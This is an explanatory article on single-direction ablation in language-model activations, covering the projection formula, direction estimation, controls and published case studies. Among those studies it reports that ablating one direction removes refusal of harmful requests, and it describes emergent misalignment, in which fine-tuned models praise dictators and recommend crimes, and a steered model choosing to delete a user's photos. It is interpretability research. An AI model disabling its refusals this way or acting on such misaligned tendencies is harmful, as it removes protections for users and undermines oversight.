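# Single-direction ablation of concepts in neural network activations: when it works

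## What is single-direction ablation?

Single-direction ablation, also called directional ablation or rank-1 ablation, is a method for testing how a neural network works. While the network runs, a researcher deletes one direction from its internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and checks what the network can no longer do. If a language model can no longer tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the deleted direction probably carried something the model needed for that task. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

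The reasoning behind ablation is older than neural networks. Neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong after it is damaged, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) treats ablation in networks as the same kind of experiment. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, undo the damage, and run the same input again.

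### Activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. The list a layer computes for one token (a word or piece of a word) is called an activation. Single-direction ablation treats an activation of d numbers geometrically, as a point in d-dimensional space or an arrow from the origin to that point.

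Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum of the input token's vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear operation and adds its output back. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

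The residual stream has no preferred axes. If you rotated the whole space and adjusted every weight matrix to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is little reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 512th, to mean anything by itself. If a concept is represented in the stream, it is more likely to be a direction that combines many coordinates.

### Concepts as directions

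A concept here is a property people can name, such as sentiment, truth or the language of a text. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions, so the more an input has the property, the further its activation extends along the corresponding direction. The activation's component along a direction is a single number that measures how far it extends that way. One activation has components along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation with large components along directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramids and peaks, and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn.

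*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, because researchers have found days of the week represented on a circle and numbers on a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim about linear representation to specify a model, a place in the model, a concept and a dataset.

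The choice of concept alone can decide the result of an ablation. For example, in a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear classifiers trained on the activations could tell black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but could tell the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy. Ablating a "black disc" direction in that network would therefore test the wrong concept.

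### More concepts than dimensions

Ordinary text involves far more concepts than a residual stream has dimensions. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, d dimensions would hold at most d concepts. Networks seem to represent more than this by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each concept was rare, the network represented more than two, but they interfered with each other. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so an activation of length 1 along one of them has a component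 of about 0.31 along each neighbour, which is a faint false signal that the neighbouring concept is present. A non-linear function after the layer can remove faint signals, and concepts that rarely occur together rarely add up their false signals. This is why representing more concepts than dimensions helps only when the concepts are rare.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the number of dimensions needed to represent m concepts when at most k are present at once. If a linear readout must recover each concept to within a fixed error, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, so for a fixed k the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper also proves that a linear readout needs close to k² times a logarithm, while about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a non-linear decoder. These theorems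 show that there is room for superposition, but not that any given language model fills it.

If another concept's direction is even slightly aligned with the ablated direction, ablation also removes part of that concept.

### Finding a direction

Before deleting a direction, a researcher has to find it. The simplest estimate is the difference in means, which is the difference between the average activation for inputs with the concept and the average for inputs without it. Dividing this difference by its length gives a unit vector v.

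A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to detect the concept from activations, gives another estimate of the direction. The probe learns a weight vector w and scores an activation h by the dot product w·h, so the direction it depends on is w scaled to length 1.

The last method starts from matched pairs, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher subtracts one activation from the other within each pair and stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top singular vector is the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (dᵢ·v)² over all the differences dᵢ.

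The methods agree on easy data. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, using positive and negative adjectives in a fixed sentence template. The difference in means and the probe direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The first principal component, taken from the activations rather than from paired differences, had a similarity of 0.95 with the difference in means. They concluded that all their methods gave noisy estimates of one direction. However, their data was about as clean as such data gets, because it came from a single template and the first layer of a small model.

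The estimates can disagree for several reasons. For example, suppose two pairs have differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average, which is also the difference in means, is (1, 0). The top singular vector is (0, 1), at right angles to the average, because the squared differences add up to 18 along the second axis and only 2 along the first. The singular vector lies along an axis where the differences vary a lot between pairs but have no consistent sign.

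Probes also differ from mean differences because the two methods look for different vectors. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction along which a network writes a concept (the representation vector), which the difference in means aims to find, from the direction that reads the concept out best (the probe vector), which a probe aims to find. They illustrate the gap with two concepts, "cat" and "happy". Suppose, for example, that the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap, so a "cat" probe that used (1, 0) would also respond to happy texts. A good probe uses (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to "happy" and has a cosine of 0.8 with the "cat" direction. Deleting the probe's direction from a pure "cat" activation (1, 0) leaves (0.36, 0.48), which points exactly along "happy". The "cat" probe now reads zero, but part of the original "cat"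 activation remains and could be mistaken for "happy".

The difference in means recovers the representation vector only if the two groups of texts are balanced in everything except the concept. If the texts with the concept are longer or more formal, the difference also includes length or formality. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that in a limited dataset, whatever happens to co-occur with the concept can contaminate the vector.

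Small samples also make the estimated direction noisy. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) estimated a direction in the 8,192-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B separately from each half of a set of 100 prompts. The two difference-in-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Directions from ridge regression, a form of linear probe, had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, although they separated unseen prompts about equally well. So a direction can classify well and still be a poor estimate of the concept's direction, which matters for ablation.

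### The operation

The ablation itself is one line of arithmetic. For an activation h and a unit vector v,

h' = h − (h·v)v

The product h·v is the component of h along v. Multiplying it by v gives a vector, and subtracting that vector from h leaves an activation with no component along v. The part of h at right angles to v doesn't change.

If h = (3, 4, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component of h along v is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 5. Subtracting 5v = (3, 4, 0) from h leaves h' = (0, 0, 2). Ablating again would change nothing, since the component of h' along v is already zero.

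Zero is not always the natural value for "nothing in particular". If activations in ordinary text have an average component of 2 along v, a component of 0 may be as strange to the later layers as one of 5, and the choice of replacement value can change the result. The alternative is to delete the component and put the average back:

h' = h − (h·v)v + 2v

In the example this gives (0, 0, 2) + (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 2). A researcher can also insert the component from a different input. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) did this in a vision transformer, which processes images. It swapped the component that encoded how far away a surface was and left the other 767 dimensions unchanged.

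When a concept occupies several directions, the same formula removes a whole subspace. Choose unit vectors v₁, …, vₖ that span the subspace and stand at right angles to one another (an orthonormal basis), and subtract every component:

h' = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − … − (h·vₖ)vₖ

Subtracting the projection onto each direction removes several directions correctly only if they are orthogonal. Suppose someone removes v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v₂ = (1, 0, 0) from h = (3, 4, 2) without first making them orthogonal. Subtracting 5v₁ and 3v₂ gives (−3, 0, 2). Because the two directions overlap, this removes their shared part twice and leaves a first component of −3 instead of 0. With an orthonormal basis for the same plane, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), the result is (0, 0, 2).

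### One layer or every layer

A researcher must also decide where to apply the formula. Deleting the direction at one layer tests how the network depends on it at that point, but later layers can compute the concept again from the rest of the activation and from the activations of other tokens. If the next layer adds (1.8, 2.4, 0) to the ablated activation (0, 0, 2), the component along v returns to 3.

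In a similar measurement, Sanghavi swapped the depth component at layer 8 of the 12-layer network. 76 percent of the effect on a depth probe remained one layer later, and 18 percent remained at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12 percent remained at the next layer. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. But the direction for depth may also change from one layer to the next, and because each layer had its own probe, this could explain some of the decay.

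The usual remedy is to remove the direction at every layer. Jalal-Kamali took a direction from layer 40 and projected it out of the residual stream at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise write the component back. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise explains that, in residual networks generally, removing a subspace persistently requires projecting the stream at every later block as well. Since the stream is a sum, this amounts to stopping every layer from writing along v. This is more thorough than ablating at one layer, but it assumes that a direction found at layer 40 represents the same concept at layers 5 and 75. If it represents something else there, the ablation deletes that too.

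A direction can also be ablated at every token or only at some. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that the model Pythia-2.8b classified correctly every time and deleted the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell to 62 percent. Deleting it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent, which showed that the model stored a good part of each review's sentiment at its punctuation.

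### Behaviour, information and side effects

After an ablation, researchers need to check whether the behaviour is gone, whether the information is gone, and whether everything else is intact. They often check one of these and write as if they had checked another.

Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a network forms a linear representation of a concept from whether its later computation uses that representation. A concept may stop affecting a model's output even though a probe can still read it from the activations. The model may also hold information that never affected its output.

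In Sanghavi's depth experiment, deleting the probe's direction at layer 5 raised the probe's average error from about 0.9 metres to 2.3 metres, while deleting random directions left it at 0.9. The ablation was designed to remove the direction the probe depended on, and Sanghavi acknowledges that the result does not show that the network uses depth to classify images. The result also does not show whether the depth information is gone. Testing that requires training a new probe on the ablated activations to see whether it can find depth some other way. Mathematicians have proved the conditions under which every linear probe must fail.

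The remaining check is for side effects. Geiger and colleagues count an ablation as a success only if the target behaviour degrades in the expected way and other behaviours do not change. Without the second condition, an ablation that broke the whole model would count as a success, because a model that outputs gibberish no longer shows the target behaviour.

### Necessity, sufficiency and random controls

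Ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails when the direction is removed. Steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to activations, tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The two methods complement each other because neither result implies the other. A direction may be sufficient but not necessary if the network can produce the behaviour another way, and it may be necessary but not sufficient if the behaviour also requires something else.

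Jalal-Kamali tested both. Llama-3.3-70B responded to 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, with a clarifying question instead of an answer. He estimated a direction for this behavior from half the prompts and steered the model along it on the other half. Without steering, the rate of clarifying questions was 40 percent. The strongest steering lowered it to 0 in one direction and raised it to 86 percent in the other. These interventions were large because the added vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer. A vector a quarter as long raised the rate only to 50 percent.

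Ablation cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 prompts, and from 23 to 5 when he exchanged the two halves. The direction is therefore necessary for most, but not all, of this behavior. Such partial results are common, and describing a direction simply as "necessary" tends to hide them.

A random control applies the same ablation to randomly chosen directions, to test whether deleting any direction would have had the same effect. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, ablating a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. It changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers each time, so it did affect the model, but not this habit. In Tigges and colleagues' experiment, deleting random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 percent. Controls like these rule out the possibility that the network is so fragile that any deletion breaks it. They are less demanding than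 they look, though, because deleting a random direction usually removes much less of an activation than deleting a direction that carries a concept. In 8,192 dimensions, a random direction holds on average only 1/8,192 of an activation's squared length. A matched control should delete the same number of directions as the concept ablation and, ideally, remove as much of the activation.

One random draw is also too few for a comparison. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports an example that used sets of network components rather than directions. Ablating one set, which seemed to write a particular signal into the late layers, reduced that signal by 0.174. Ablating 100 random sets of the same kind reduced it by 0.141 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.108, so the first result was well within the range of chance. A comparison with only one random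 set could have made it look real, if that set happened to have a small effect. Another set, of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens), scored 0.638 on the same test, higher than all 100 random draws.

Even a well-controlled ablation can't show how a network uses a concept, only that it does. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the experiment represents whether the concept is present or erased, but not the values the concept can take or what the network computes from them.

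## Which behaviours has removing one direction switched off?

In a few published cases, removing one direction has nearly switched off a behaviour. More often it has only weakened the behaviour, and in at least one case it made the behaviour more common. The experiments differ a lot in how well they rule out other explanations, so their controls matter as much as the size of the effect.

### Sentiment and refusal

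In a 2023 experiment on film reviews, Tigges and colleagues deleted the sentiment direction from a model's activations, and its accuracy at labelling the reviews positive or negative fell from 100 to 62 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model lost 76 percent of its advantage over chance. Deleting the direction at the commas alone caused nearly half of that loss.

In another test, the researchers replaced the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation, which removes any information specific to that review. Accuracy fell by 19 points, one point more than when they removed only the sentiment direction. So for this task, almost all the useful information at the commas seems to have lain along that direction.

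Tigges and colleagues kept only reviews that the model classified correctly, so accuracy could only fall. This favoured a large effect, but it is a small concern because removing random directions barely changed accuracy. The way they chose the direction matters more. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping the component along it between a positive and a negative text changes the model's answer as much as possible. In the smaller Pythia-1.4b, swapping the component along a direction found this way reversed the model's answer for 53.5 percent of phrase pairs from real reviews, compared with 17.4 percent for the difference in means estimated from the same template sentences. An ablation that used the difference in means might therefore have reduced the model's accuracy much less.

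*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that removing one direction stopped each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless ones. Several later studies copied this design. Whether refusal occupies only one dimension is a separate question.

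### Asking a question instead of answering

Jalal-Kamali studied a subtler habit, asking clarifying questions, which the paper calls derails. Given the same 100 requests, Claude Opus 4.7 derailed 60 times, Llama-3.3-70B 42 times, and the other four models at most 5 times each. Ablation requires access to a model's weights, and Jalal-Kamali ran it only on Llama, the only one of the six models whose public weights matched the version tested.

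Removing the derail direction cut the number of derails by more than half in both sets of 50 test prompts, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In the first set, 14 prompts stopped producing a derail and 2 started. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. These counts are more convincing than the totals because more prompts would have started producing derails if the ablation had only shuffled the model's answers.

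It is less clear what the direction represents. Jalal-Kamali trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether a derail would follow. The probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had written none of these responses, reached 0.72. Jalal-Kamali argues that the requests that lead to derails are more ambiguous, and that any competent model represents that ambiguity.

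So the direction may partly represent how ambiguous the request is, and partly the model's tendency to ask about it. Removing either would reduce the number of clarifying questions, so we can't distinguish them with this ablation.

### Giving in to pushback

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction behind this behaviour in eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions from a pool of 568, then pushed back by expressing doubt, citing an expert, sounding upset or saying that other people disagreed. They worded each kind of pushback five ways so that no result would depend on one sentence. When a model had first answered correctly, they counted a change to a wrong answer as a flip and keeping the correct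 answer as a hold.

To estimate the direction, they took the difference in means between flips and holds within each question, then averaged the differences across questions. Comparing all flips with all holds could instead have found a direction that separates hard questions from easy ones.

They also set a test in advance that a direction had to pass to count as usable. They refitted the direction with one question left out, measured the component along it for each conversation about that question, and repeated this for every question. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen hold, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To pass, a direction needed an AUROC that was at least 0.70 and clearly higher than the same procedure gave with the flip and hold labels shuffled within each question.

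The positive control used the same pipeline to find a direction that separates conversations with pushback from those without it. This direction reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models, so the pipeline can find a direction when one exists. This is an easy test, though, because the two kinds of conversation contain visibly different text.

No model below 7 billion parameters passed the gate. Most of the directions that failed still scored above their shuffled baselines, so they would have passed a test of statistical significance alone. The three larger models passed, with scores of 0.778 for Qwen-7B, 0.720 for Qwen-14B and 0.710 for Llama-8B. Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction at every layer in two of these models, and in Qwen-1.5B as a negative control.

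| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 (failed the gate) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Only Qwen-7B clearly changed, flipping about 27 percent less often. The share of conversations in which it gave up its answer without committing to another fell only slightly, from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, so it was keeping its correct answers more often and not just evading the question.

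Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction clears the gate predicts whether removing it will matter. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from three models, and the interval for Qwen-1.5B, the negative control, includes −4.8, so the control doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen-7B. The control is also a different model. Aamir and Bin Adil did not remove random directions from Qwen-7B itself, which would have directly tested whether any deletion makes that model flip less.

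The null result for Llama-8B is firmer, because its interval excludes a drop of 4.8 points. But the software that performed the ablations made this model produce repetitive text in 13 percent of conversations, equally often with and without the ablation, so the test ran on a model that was not behaving normally. Qwen-14B would have been a fourth case, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed its ablation because of a spending limit. They predict that it would show no effect.

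Effects of this size can also easily appear or disappear by accident. Aamir and Bin Adil found that running a model at lower numerical precision changed about one label in ten on the same prompts, so they ran every experiment at full precision.

### The pain axis

In these experiments, the models already showed the behaviour before ablation. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tried ablating a direction whose associated behaviour hardly appears without steering. They contrasted sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. In each of 25 models, the difference in mean activations, with some unrelated variation removed, gave a direction that separated the two groups. Its AUROC on held-out sentences was between 0.91 and 1.00 for the more natural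 of their two datasets.

When the researchers steered the models along this direction on neutral prompts, such as ones about putting receipts in a drawer, the models at first wrote about vague discomfort. As the researchers increased the strength, the text turned to worthlessness and failure, and then to repetition or nonsense.

Tagliabue and colleagues also gave steered models a choice between two buttons. In the main test, one button would permanently delete the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other did nothing. A version of Qwen 2.5 32B, which they had fine-tuned to engage with the task, never chose deletion without steering. It chose deletion 13 percent of the time when they added random directions of the same length, and 75 percent of the time when they added the pain direction. When the alternative was to delete the user's spam folder, it chose to delete the photos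 94 percent of the time.

Steering seems to have made the model more likely to answer with the harmful option, whatever the question was. Trying to escape pain would not explain its choices, because when one button offered relief with no downside, the steered model pressed it less often than the unsteered one, 56 percent of the time against 86 percent. The steered model did not consistently prefer harm either. When asked in separate trials which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times on 52 percent of prompts.

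The researchers tested the ablation on 100 conversations in which the user gaslights, insults, rejects or accuses the model, because these had produced some of the largest components along the pain direction. Removing the direction made no noticeable difference in 24 of the 25 models.

Tagliabue and colleagues measured how much of the component was left after each kind of ablation, a simple check that matters most when the result is null. The component fell to zero at every layer when they edited the weights so that the model could no longer write along the direction, and close to zero when they removed a subspace of several pain directions. Deleting the direction while the model was running was less reliable, and one such method reduced the component by only about 40 percent. They therefore put more confidence in the null results from the first two methods, and accept that the others may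 come from faults in their own implementation.

The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the smallest chat model tested, which began to treat hostile messages as jokes. It replied to "You think nothing. You feel nothing" with "That's a good one!" None of 100 responses did this before the ablation, compared with 17 after removing the main pain direction and 26 after also removing a second pain direction. Removing fear, negative-emotion or random directions produced no such replies.

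Even the trustworthy null results are weak evidence about whether the pain direction is necessary for anything. The models showed no distress in these conversations before the ablation, so there was none to remove. They mostly agreed with the user or repeated that AI has no feelings. Ablation also couldn't reduce harmful choices, because the unsteered Qwen chose the harmful button in 0 of 560 trials after 140 conversations in which the user mistreated it.

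### Emergent misalignment

The most detailed and most disputed evidence concerns emergent misalignment. Sometimes a model fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20 percent of its answers to 8 selected questions and in 6 percent of its answers to a broader set of 48.

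Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

If all these models have learned the same general tendency, and it lies along one direction, removing that direction from any of them should restore good behaviour. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* tested this in 2025 on several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B. The versions were trained by adding adapters, which are small sets of new weights, and leaving the original weights fixed. The paper took the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers from a version with nine adapters, trained on bad medical advice. An answer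 counted as misaligned if GPT-4o scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Before the ablation, 11.25 percent of this model's answers were misaligned. Removing a different direction at each layer brought the rate to 0. Removing the same direction, taken from layer 24, at every layer brought it to 1 percent.

More surprisingly, removing the medical model's direction from another version of Qwen2.5-14B lowered that model's rate of misaligned answers from 20.2 to 4.5 percent. This second model was trained on extreme-sports advice, with 336 larger adapters. Conversely, adding a misalignment direction to the ordinary chat model caused up to half of its answers to be misaligned.

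Incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, so an ablation that damaged the model's writing would also lower the rate of misaligned answers. Ed and Anna removed a random vector for comparison, but this only partly rules out that possibility, because removing a random vector usually takes away much less of an activation.

### A second direction with a cosine of 0.04

Ed and Anna also produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter that only adds multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream. That vector was nearly unrelated to the misalignment direction at the same layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. Two random directions in this model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.014. This is a complication because the adapter is in effect a steering vector learned in training, so one would expect it to lie close to the misalignment direction.

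Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's vector lowered misalignment by 30 percent, even though the cosine between the two is only 0.04. At that cosine, the removal deletes just 0.16 percent (0.04²) of the vector's squared length. Ed and Anna take this as evidence that both vectors contain some of the same relevant direction, along with a lot of noise.

The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because most of the misalignment survived. Removing the direction from the entire residual stream at that layer lowered misalignment by 76 percent, and removing it at every layer lowered it by 98 percent. Ed and Anna suggest that later layers turn the two different vectors into similar signals. When they steered with each vector separately, the changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42, far above 0.04. This could explain why ablation at every layer worked so well,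 since it would also remove the signal in later layers, after the two vectors' effects had become similar. It also means that training did not necessarily change the model along a direction just because removing that direction works.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, again found that different fine-tunes converge on one linear representation of general misalignment. The researchers also found a separate linear representation of the narrow behaviour, which a model can learn if its training includes an extra penalty. Without that penalty, the model tends to learn the general version, which achieves lower loss and is more stable.

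### When the direction comes from different training data

Ed and Anna's models were both trained on bad advice, which is an important limit on the transfer between them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., August 2026) compared directions from models trained on advice with directions from models trained on code. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 across layers, while the medical and insecure-code directions averaged −0.04.

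Part of the difference seems to come from the format of the training data. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code functions that returned the same advice. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from this version had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the original advice. The change of format also reduced the rate of emergent misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent across the models and datasets they tried.

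They then removed directions from a version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice. Without ablation, 4.48 percent of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent.

Ablation ignores the sign of a direction, because replacing v with −v in h − (h·v)v gives the same result. The increase therefore can't be explained by the two directions pointing opposite ways, and at −0.04 they are close to a right angle anyway. The insecure-code direction may carry something that restrains misaligned answers in the medical model, so that ablating it removes the restraint. Or zero may be an unusual value for this component, and setting it to zero may have disturbed the later layers. Li and colleagues' comparison does not include a random direction, so it can't show whether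 the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction. It does show that if ablating a direction reduces misalignment in one model, ablating the same direction won't necessarily do so in another.

Li and colleagues regard emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from the training data. To test this, they measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the training data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data, with a rank correlation between distance and harmfulness that averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If they are right, removing a misalignment direction should work best on models whose training data resembles the data used to find it. That fits both the successful transfer from medical to sports advice and the failure with insecure code.

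### Persona directions

Others explain emergent misalignment as a change of persona, the character whose words the model is producing. On this account, a model trained on reckless advice starts writing like a reckless person on every subject. Nadaf (July 2026) looked for such a persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The words were identical, so the difference in activations should reflect who is speaking rather than what they say. Nadaf extracted four directions in this way for each of four subject areas. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008. The ablation shows that the timing of the removal matters, but it removed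 several directions at once, so it can't show that removing any single direction is enough.

Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to 0. It also made the answers more coherent, so broken text does not explain the drop. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. But removing the first subspace also lowered the model's score for giving the kind of bad advice in its training data from 0.902 to 0, so the intervention may simply have stopped the model from learning to give bad advice at all. This score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it is not independent evidence.

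Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, eliminated 36 percent of the misalignment, with a 95 percent interval from 17 to 52 percent. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect. Ed and Anna achieved reductions of 78 to 91 percent with one direction in the same base model, but the two studies used different questions and judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Two differences in method are also likely reasons for the gap. Ed and Anna estimated their direction from a misaligned model's answers and removed it at every layer, while Nadaf took the subspace from the original model and intervened at three layers.

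Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that shows why removing a persona direction differs from steering a model away from it. In a 7-billion-parameter model, steering against the direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the subtraction, which had made the component along the direction negative. Ablation sets that component to zero, so training has no negative value to correct. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

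### What the successful cases have in common

These cases are few, and researchers are more likely to publish ablations that work. Any general rule drawn from them is therefore an inference.

In every clear success, the model already showed the behaviour often enough for a drop to be visible. The direction was also closely connected to that behaviour. Jalal-Kamali, Aamir and Bin Adil, and Ed and Anna all estimated the direction by comparing cases in which the model showed the behaviour with cases in which it did not. Tigges and colleagues used template sentences but optimised the direction for its effect on the model's answers. In contrast, the pain direction came from sentences about pain, not from anything the models had done. The insecure-code direction came from misaligned answers, but from a model with different training.

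A high probe score does not guarantee that removing a direction will change behaviour. The pain direction separated its sentences better than the capitulation direction in Qwen-7B separated flips from holds, yet removing the pain direction changed almost nothing. Aamir and Bin Adil may be right that a better score predicts a larger effect, but probably only for directions estimated from the behaviour itself.

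Removing the direction at every layer doesn't explain the difference either, since Aamir and Bin Adil did this in both Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. Llama-8B met every condition that the successful cases met. It flipped often, and its direction came from its own flips and holds and passed the gate. Removing that direction still had no effect, so these conditions may make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

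## Does removing the direction remove the information?

Removing a direction can stop a behaviour while leaving the information it relied on fully readable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose a concept y is either 1 or −1, and a network stores it twice, in the activation h = (y, y). A linear probe may learn to read only the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate gives h' = (0, y). The old probe now gives the same output for every input, but a new probe trained on h' reads y from the second coordinate without error.

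The effect on behaviour depends on which coordinate the later layers use. If they use the first, performance collapses. If they use the second, performance doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network has no use for y. Neither result shows whether the network needs information about y, because ablating the first coordinate leaves that information in the second.

Ablating a different single direction, v = (1, 1)/√2, does remove the information. The component of h along v is √2·y, and subtracting √2·y·v = (y, y) leaves (0, 0) for both values of y. The two class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so v is the direction of the difference between them.

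### Deleting one probe direction after another

Before anyone had proved which direction to delete, researchers dealt with leftover information by repeating the ablation. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes one version, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and deletes the classifier's direction from the activations, or all the directions its weights span if there are more than two classes. It repeats both steps on what remains until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so no deletion removes the same part twice.

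Ravfogel and colleagues repeatedly removed gender directions from GloVe embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. They took the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent after 35 rounds of removal. They inferred that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

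The number of INLP rounds needed to remove linear information about a concept is a poor estimate of the concept's rank. In the (y, y) example, INLP could take two rounds to achieve what removing one well-chosen direction would. Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only the difference-in-means direction and got protection comparable to 35 rounds of INLP. Their edit also changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less, although INLP did better on one test of biased word associations.

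R-LACE, an adversarial method that Ravfogel and other colleagues published in 2022, searches for better directions to delete. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and an eraser of limited rank trained to prevent this. R-LACE chooses what to delete by how badly a newly trained classifier does afterwards, whereas INLP deletes whatever direction the current classifier uses.

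### Amnesic probing

Researchers can erase a concept to test whether the network was using it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues first trained a probe to check that a property could be read from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They then ran INLP until no linear classifier scored more than one point above the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer, and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

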